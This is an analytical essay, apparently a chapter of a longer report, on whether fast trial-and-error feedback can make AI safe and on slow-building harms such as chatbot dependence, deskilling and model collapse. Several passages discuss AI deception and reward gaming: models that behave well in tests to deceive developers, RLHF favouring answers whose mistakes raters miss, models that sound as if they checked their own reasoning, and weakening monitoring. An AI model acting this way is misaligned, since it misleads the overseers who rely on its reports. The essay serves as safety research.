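In 2026 OpenAI responded to risks that arose before release by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did so after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious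 alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

This feedback is very fast, but a model that can break into other computers could do harm in less than an hour. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. Developers would then have to argue in advance that a run is safe, as well as learning from what happens.

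### Making hard problems testable

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that the most dangerous problems will be those where trial and error fails. But a problem with poor feedback today may have better feedback later. Feedback varies in how soon results arrive, how clear they are, and how many attempts researchers get. Researchers can often improve one of these even if they can't improve them all.

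One way to get feedback sooner is to restate the problem. Eliciting latent knowledge, for example, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Nobody can yet test a solution on the far more capable systems that worry researchers most. But one researcher can propose a training method, and another can look for a counterexample, such as a situation where the method would reward a convincing lie. This may take only an afternoon. Another way is to study what happens inside a model, to find hidden problems before its behaviour goes wrong.

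Arunkumar and colleagues also made a hard problem testable. Checking whether a model has given the right reasons for a decision is usually difficult, so they chose a setting where a computer could list the right reasons. The easier version of a problem may leave out what made the original hard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own experiment, in which the gold model was correct by definition, so they could not study what happens when human raters prefer an answer that only looks good.

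### When speed helps

Fast loops are most useful when the harm shows up within the loop, someone measures it, and the developer can reverse the change. Composer's two faults met all three conditions. Sycophancy also showed up within a single conversation, but OpenAI wasn't measuring it before release, so the public found the problem first. If flattery changes how people make decisions over several years, even a good test of single conversations may not detect that effect.

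Whether a developer can reverse a change depends partly on how it released the model. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled. If it had published the model's weights, people could have kept using the faulty version on their own machines. A rollback also doesn't undo harm the model has already caused. Someone who stopped taking their medication on ChatGPT's advice that Saturday could have been seriously ill by the time OpenAI restored the old version on Tuesday.

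## Which failures can a fast loop repeat without noticing?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days because users noticed and complained. When neither users nor developers notice a fault, it can persist through many releases, however short the cycle. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes several ways this could happen.

He begins with engineers' usual method, which is to try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. He argues that if this method is enough to make advanced AI safe, people will probably survive anyway, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. Two of these were already familiar. A model's abilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the design right the first time, or a model might behave well in tests to deceive them. Most of the essay covers more ordinary failures.

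### Problems that training hides

One of Wentworth's examples is a software executive who pays developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they can also earn the money by making the program fail without reporting an error. The count falls either way. When errors are hidden, customers still meet the same failures, and probably more over time, since developers can't fix problems they don't know about.

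He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same effect. Raters mark down the mistakes they notice, so training removes many of these, but it also favours answers whose mistakes raters tend to miss. This can happen even if the model isn't very capable and has no intention of hiding anything. Composer's broken tool calls were a small example, because they kept likely failures out of the training data.

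Large organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, and society survives. Wentworth accepts this, but thinks the only reason such failures haven't killed everyone is that killing everyone was very hard with twentieth-century technology.

### Questions nobody asked

Developers can also miss a fault that nothing is hiding, because they never ask about it. Wentworth imagines someone asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, and its owner publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. He could have learned the answer from the model, but not from testing the generator's power output, even a thousand times.

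*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used algorithm for picking out American patients who needed extra care. It used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs, and so favoured white patients over Black patients. The health system had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so low costs didn't mean good health. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would have passed tests against costs, however often they were repeated. Researchers exposed the fault in 2019 by comparing the algorithm's scores with records of patients' illnesses.

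Wentworth doubts that developers could rely on an AI system to tell them which questions they are missing. He imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, and to find out he would have to mix explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. A cautious lord could test a pinch of powder, so the example applies best where even a small test is dangerous or slow.

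Current models don't seem good at finding the missing questions either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Leaded petrol

Wentworth uses leaded petrol as a historical example of a harm that takes decades to appear. In December 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and in February 1923 a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded petrol. Engines did run more smoothly, but Wentworth argues that no laboratory test could have revealed the harm, because it would have had to run for decades on a large scale.

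In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill. The manufacturer suspended sales the following year, and Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease, warned that the lead would endanger the public as well. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent a few months studying drivers and garage workers. Sales resumed after the committee reported in January 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban, though it cautioned that longer experience might reveal chronic illness.

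Strong evidence of harm to ordinary children came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests. By then American regulators had begun to cut the lead in petrol, partly because it ruined catalytic converters. The United States banned lead in road fuel from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, about one spruce rotation (98 years) after the first sale in Dayton.

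Manufacturers responded to an early signal by making their plants safer, but they went on selling leaded petrol, much as German foresters had responded to insect damage by putting up nesting boxes. If the committee had repeated its study every few months, it would have learned more about adults in garages, but almost nothing about how lead affects a child over ten years.

### Goals that are hard to measure quickly

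Wentworth's most general argument comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Someone who wants to persuade a voter called Bob to choose Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. This method can't be used to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because the results would take years to arrive, and even then Bob would have to understand what had caused them.

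Christiano also points out that police can reduce reported crime more easily than they can prevent crime, and that it is easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Short-term trial and error favours the goal that people can measure. Christiano expects people to spot and repair the resulting failures for a while, but he expects the repairs to eventually become too complicated to follow and human influence to gradually decline.

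Some goals are merely slow to measure, such as whether a pupil can write well at eighteen, and waiting solves that. But whether Bob chose well depends partly on what he should want, and thirty years of results may not settle it. Wentworth puts most weight on the difficulty of knowing what to want. He argues that engineers in other fields usually know what they want, while working that out is a central part of AI alignment. By this standard the foresters had an easier task, because they knew they wanted a lasting supply of timber.

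Sometimes developers need only a longer test to catch a failure. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) had GPT-4 write Twitter posts and repeatedly revise them to attract more engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, even when Pan told the model to avoid toxicity. The model didn't change between rounds, so a test of its first posts would have missed the problem. Among the Claude 3 models, the effect was stronger in larger ones. Pan suggests that evaluators run more feedback cycles before they judge a model. These models are now old, and toxicity is fairly easy to measure once someone looks for it.

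### Does the loop have to work or fail?

Several readers thought Wentworth had presented a false choice between a loop that works and one that fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it may help substantially without being sufficient.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which raters can see 70. Training removes 60 of the visible faults and turns the other 10 into faults that raters miss. The raters now see none, but the model has 40 hidden faults, up from 30. Wentworth would stress this increase, while his critics would point out that the total has fallen from 100 to 40. We can't tell who is right from the counts alone, because one hidden fault could be worse than all the others together.

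Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible faults anyway, because customers complain and engineers keep lists of bugs. Extra research on RLHF would matter only if these repairs fell just short of what safety requires, which he thinks very unlikely. He is also almost certain that trial and error will fail to align artificial general intelligence. One critic found it odd that he supported this claim by quoting Christiano, who is far less pessimistic.

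Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. But he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from failures before then, because researchers can study small-scale versions of the failures they fear. Even if faults in ordinary products taught developers little about the worst risks, experiments designed to expose those risks might teach them a lot. But nothing forces developers to solve the problems these experiments reveal before they build something more powerful. German foresters were also free to ignore König when he asked them to keep old stands for comparison, and they felled most of the stands.

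In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms tests Wentworth's argument on an imaginary AI system about as capable as a thousand very clever people who think fast and work well together. The system is already roughly corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. Its developers read its reasoning, examine its internal workings and set traps to catch bad behaviour. Harms thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail, but doesn't accept that failure is certain.

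Harms roughly guesses the chance that each of three dangers would ruin the project: 25 percent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 percent for deception, and 70 percent for confusion about what corrigibility is. If these are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. But if confused developers are also worse at spotting deception, the failures will tend to occur together, and the chance of escaping all three will be somewhat higher.

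In the discussion that followed, Wentworth objected that training can reward a model for *sounding* as if it has searched its own reasoning for problems, but can't directly reward the search. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher sees only a student's answers, but can set harder questions, leave the room, and ask for an essay on the principles. At some point it becomes reasonable to say that the student knows algebra. Wentworth replied that people who measure something easy in place of something hidden usually misunderstand how the two are connected. Harms's teacher has a good answer to part of this, because each new test rules out a different way of faking, while setting the same equation a hundred times would rule out very few.

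### Predictions that change what they predict

A loop can also go wrong when its measurements are accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. For instance, a bank may charge more interest when its model predicts a higher risk of default, and the extra interest may cause more borrowers to default.

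Suppose all borrowers look alike to the model, so it predicts one default rate for everyone. The actual rate is 10 percent plus half the predicted rate. The bank scores the model by squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. After each round, it retrains the model to fit the latest data.

| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
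| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 0.130 |
| 3 | 15% | 17.5% | 0.145 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 18.75% | 0.1525 |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

Every retraining looks like an improvement when the bank makes it. On the data from round 1, predicting 10 percent instead of zero would reduce the error from 0.100 to 0.090. But the bank responds to the higher prediction by raising interest rates, more people default, and the error in round 2 is 0.130. The predictions settle at 20 percent, where the prediction matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

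The bank's first model had the lowest error by the bank's own score. Its prediction of zero was wrong, but it kept interest low and halved the number of defaults compared with the stable model. A bank that retrains every day will reach the worse result sooner than one that retrains every year. If its staff compare rounds, they will see the error rising, but they may well blame the economy, as Sterman's players blamed their customers.

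Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* measures how much the data shift when the model changes, *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. In the loan example, *ε* is 0.5 and both *γ* and *β* are 2, so the condition holds, and each retraining halves the distance to the stable prediction. But if each extra point of predicted risk caused 1.2 extra points of actual default, predictions would climb from 10 to 22 to 36 percent and keep rising until everyone defaulted.

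They also show that the stable and best models are at most 2*Lε*/*γ* apart, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. So if people barely react to predictions, ordinary retraining comes close to the best model. In the loan example, *L* is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the two predictions are within 50 percentage points of each other.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found conditions under which a developer can search directly for the model with the lowest error after people have reacted. This requires learning how people respond to different models, for example by trying several of them. The bank could charge some randomly chosen borrowers less interest and compare their default rates with those of other borrowers. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allowed people's reactions to depend on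 the past as well as on the latest model. They also studied a method in which the developer waits longer before retraining. If borrowers take a year to respond to a change in interest rates, a bank that retrains every week is fitting data from people who are still reacting to earlier models.

Predictions can also change what people record. Baumann cites PredPol, a crime prediction system that disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but software sends more police to one of them. The police will probably record more offences there, and a new version trained on those records will again send more police to that district.

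### Longer tasks and slower tests

Developers have been able to test models quickly partly because the tasks were short. METR tracks how this is changing with a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. A year later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's chart as four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to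 measure.

The 12 hours is the time a skilled person would need. A model might finish the same task in twenty minutes or work on it for three days, so the figure doesn't measure how long one test takes to run. Tasks this long do make testing more expensive, because someone has to find out how long people need to complete them. In January 2026 METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

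The exact length of AI time horizons is uncertain, though their growth is well established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples don't mean equal progress, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

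Models may also do worse at ordinary work than their test results suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of how long the tasks are that models complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal use of AI and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being messier than benchmarks.

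Longer tasks slow the loop most when no program can check the answer. Evaluators need roughly 100 attempts to estimate a success rate near 50 percent to within about 10 percentage points. If a person can check each attempt in a tenth of the time they would need to do the task, checking 100 attempts takes 10 hours for one-hour tasks and 120 hours for 12-hour tasks. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is also harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

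A model's own running time adds a separate delay. Developers can run a hundred copies at once, but they still have to wait more than a week to see a fault that appears only in the second week of work. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that long runs had produced failures its earlier evaluations had missed. A test is also less informative when the model suspects it is being tested, which is a problem for the oversight that the UK AI Security Institute discusses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

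Even so, a two-week loop would fit about 2,600 times into a 100-year forestry rotation. That speed helps with any fault that a two-week run can reveal.

### What another clean result adds

Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a certain serious fault, and a 30 percent chance that their test can't detect it at all. If the test can detect the fault, each round has a 50 percent chance of catching it.

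After one clean round, the chance that the model has the fault falls from 20 to 14 percent. It is 7 percent after ten clean rounds and still 7 percent after a thousand, because any fault that remains after ten is almost certainly one the test can't detect, and more rounds of the same test provide no evidence about such a fault. If the developers have also been training the model to pass the test, they should probably put the initial chance that the test can't detect the fault above 30 percent, since training removes the faults that the test can detect and may hide others. Ten clean rounds of a second test, equally likely to be unable to detect the fault but for unrelated reasons, would lower the chance of a fault from 7 percent to about 2.

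## Which effects of AI in use take years to appear?

Some harms build up over many answers, so developers can't find them by testing answers one at a time. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to solve ten maths problems a week. Every solution is correct and clearly explained, so an evaluator who grades them finds nothing wrong. But over a 40-week school year, the pupil misses the practice of solving 400 problems.

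Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCLE*, call a model's immediate outputs its primary effects. Secondary effects are the results of those outputs in daily life, such as a teacher relying on a chatbot's judgement of an essay. Tertiary effects, such as a change in a company's productivity, build up over longer periods. They argue that most evaluations cover only primary effects, but that the psychological harms people link to chatbots come from long patterns of use.

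Schwartz and colleagues propose that evaluators first ask the people in a school or workplace what worries them, then turn each worry into observable behaviour. In a school, this might mean recording how often pupils accept a chatbot's answer without checking it. The evaluators would then test the system with real users and keep monitoring it after it is introduced. Schwartz and colleagues admit that many teams couldn't sustain this work alone.

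*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) warns that people may attribute a result to the model when workload or incentives caused it. This problem applies even to the effects below that appear soonest.

### Weeks to months: loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI of how chatbots affect people's social lives. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

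People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and socialized less at the end of the month, after adjusting for their levels at the start. They also depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. The coefficient for daily time was 0.10 on a five-point scale of emotional dependence and 0.03 on a four-point scale of loneliness.

But the worrying result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because people chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so when loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible. They first reported small advantages for voice over text, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot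 Use* (2025), another account of the same trial, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence about cause because it randomized the chatbot's personality. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

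In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew. People came to enjoy these chatbots less but became more attached to them, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

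This delay matters for training because a developer who compares two versions after one conversation will overestimate how much people will like the warmer one a month later. Kirk and colleagues think the short-term ratings commonly used in training lead to this error. A four-week test would catch it, so the feedback is slow only compared with the usual loop.

Other short trials found little harm or some benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to the companion chatbot Replika or to an activity without AI. After 21 days, they found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a one-week experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session. Loneliness also fell in the control group but was significantly lower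 in the chatbot group on four of the seven days.

Year-long studies are less reassuring, but they aren't randomized. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

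*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start didn't directly predict lower well-being at the end. But people who were still using the chatbot intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This indirect effect was small, about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use.

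Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so they can't tell which changed first. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out. Attachment to a chatbot can appear within a month, but after several years of study researchers still disagree about whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek them out.

### Months: loss of skill

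In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They judge their own performance partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent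 of 648.

In the months after the AI was introduced, doctors using it had a detection rate of 25.3 percent. A trial that compared only days with and without AI would have shown a gain of about 3 percentage points. But the rates with and without AI were both lower than the doctors' rate before the AI was introduced. If the decline is real, the AI looked useful partly because it had made the doctors worse at detection without it.

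The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients also differed in age, sex and reasons for the examination. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as we would expect if some of those high rates had been luck. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

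In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani also cautioned against blaming AI alone. In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may redirect their attention when a machine takes over part of the work. They might search each frame less carefully but put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This would be harmful only if clinics failed to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that they intended their study to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill.

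Better evidence came from Norway in June 2026, when Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
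|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely in those clinics, but does not rule out a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the studies used different outcome measures.

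Every Norwegian doctor went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Unlike the Norwegian doctors, the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI. They may have become less attentive on the days without it, and this could wear off once the AI is removed permanently.

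### What the learning trials found

People who are still learning a skill have more to lose than experienced doctors because they may never acquire it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 839 Turkish high school students. Those who practised maths with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more problems during practice, but on a later exam without AI they scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group, who had practised without it. That difference is enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Students whose version of GPT-4 withheld direct answers did about as well on the exam as the control group.

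*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a quicker version of this effect. In one experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and gave up more readily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an average loss of about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 participants, concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

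Other trials had more favorable results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports that unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unassisted exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access produced a smaller, statistically insignificant gain. This reverses the Turkish pattern, so withholding answers isn't a reliable remedy. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

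The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged lecturers to design AI tools for their own courses, and students who had these tools did better in supervised, in-person exams. This is good evidence that AI can help when a teacher chooses how students use it, but many students use an ordinary chatbot alone at home.

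The longest-running evidence on unsupervised use is observational. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial maths platover the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared results by how easily a chatbot could solve each problem and by whether students were supervised. They found that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Because nobody assigned students to use AI, the conclusion depends on the differences in results having no other cause.

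The effects of lost practice can appear within an afternoon, and much of the disagreement between trials seems to come from how people use the AI. But none of these trials covers pupils who draft with a chatbot from the age of ten. Most university students in 2026 had left primary school before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a trial with them can't measure what happens to someone who never learned to write or calculate without AI.

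### Years: software upkeep and junior staff

Programmers learn quickly whether a program runs, but much more slowly whether anyone can still change it five years later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise.

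This is evidence against the fear that AI would flood companies with broken code. Still, if the share of changes that are reversed stays the same while output doubles, the number of reversed changes doubles too. Developers also reverse a change mainly when someone notices a problem with it. They would have no reason to reverse code that works but duplicates other code, contains an undiscovered security hole, or makes sense to nobody on the team.

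Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, compared coding activity with finished products. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Much of the extra code may have been of little use, or review and testing may not have kept up. Either way, a company that counted only code would overestimate its gains.

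Neither study could observe maintenance over many years. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year, and each adds one hour of maintenance in every later year. After five years, the team spends 5,000 hours a year on maintenance. If AI doubles the team's output, that becomes 10,000 hours, but the increase builds gradually, long after managers have recorded the gain in output. However, AI may also do the maintenance. Models have been improving quickly at long software tasks, so a model released in 2030 may easily repair code that confuses developers now, and the team would then avoid much of the predicted work.

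The other possible harm is a shortage of experienced people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who used the AI to understand the code tended to retain more than those who had it do the work. But they chose their own approach, so the more motivated engineers may have asked better questions.

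Companies may also hire fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The August 2025 version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could also partly explain the American decline.

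Even if AI caused all of it, these figures measure jobs, and the predicted shortage of skill would come later. If a beginner needs eight years to become a senior engineer, a company that stopped hiring beginners in 2026 would first miss them in 2034. Until then, it would have the same senior staff and a smaller wage bill. It would be like a forester who stops planting but keeps felling mature trees, and who has good harvests until the missing trees would have been ready to fell. Each company also has a reason to let its competitors train beginners. But the prediction assumes that companies will still need senior engineers in 2034, which is hard to know because AI is improving so fast.

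### Several model generations: training on model-made text

Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, and models now write some of that text. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model learns from the output of the one before, the output becomes less and less varied, which they called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can prevent the collapse by adding the new text to the original data instead of throwing the earlier data away.

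Suppose, for example, that a model has to learn only the average height of a population whose heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. The first model learns from 100 real people, so its typical error is 7/√100, or 0.7 centimetres. Each later model learns from 100 heights generated by the previous model. For simplicity, assume that every model reproduces the spread of heights correctly.

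If each model is trained only on the latest 100 heights, it carries over the previous model's error and adds a new one, typically 0.7 centimetres. The squares of independent errors add on average, so the typical error after *k* generations is 0.7 × √*k* centimetres, which reaches 7 centimetres by the hundredth generation.

If each model instead learns from all the heights so far, the new ones make up only 1/*k* of the data in generation *k*, and the new error counts for only 1/*k* of its size. The typical error is then

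0.7 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays below 0.9 centimetres however many generations follow.

Real developers fall between these cases, since they keep old text, collect new human writing and filter out some of what models produce. They can also add information from outside the model, for example by keeping only programs that pass their tests. Leading models have improved greatly since 2024 even as more model-written text has appeared online, so the predicted collapse hasn't happened to them. Researchers can also test for this risk unusually quickly, by training ten small models in a row instead of waiting for ten commercial generations.

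*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people choose which outputs are used to train the next model. The developer selects first, and the public then selects by sharing and upvoting. The paper assumes that the original human data become a vanishing share of the collection, even though old data stay in it.

Suppose half of a model's answers are cheerful and half are plain. When people compare one of each, they choose the cheerful answer 60 percent of the time. If the next model learns from the winners of random pairs, 55 percent of its answers will be cheerful. After ten rounds, 89 percent will be cheerful, although people still choose the plain answer in 40 percent of comparisons between the two styles.

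Falahati and colleagues prove that agreement between the developer and the public doesn't protect variety. If they have the same favourites, everything else disappears. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If they share no favourites, the developer's survive, and the public can only choose among those. The proofs assume that tastes stay fixed and that each model copies the selected data exactly. A steady supply of new human writing would weaken the effect. The result is therefore a prediction about what future training data might contain, and nobody has measured the effect across the industry.

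### Decades: losing influence over institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. They note that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes and make decisions, which gives those who run them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet existed without it.

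In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. Most people can buy what they need because other people pay them to work. The argument is that AI could break this connection between work and spending in several steps.

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, including management. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't.
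2. Less money goes to wages, so ordinary consumers have less influence over what the economy produces.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. The companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the earlier steps.

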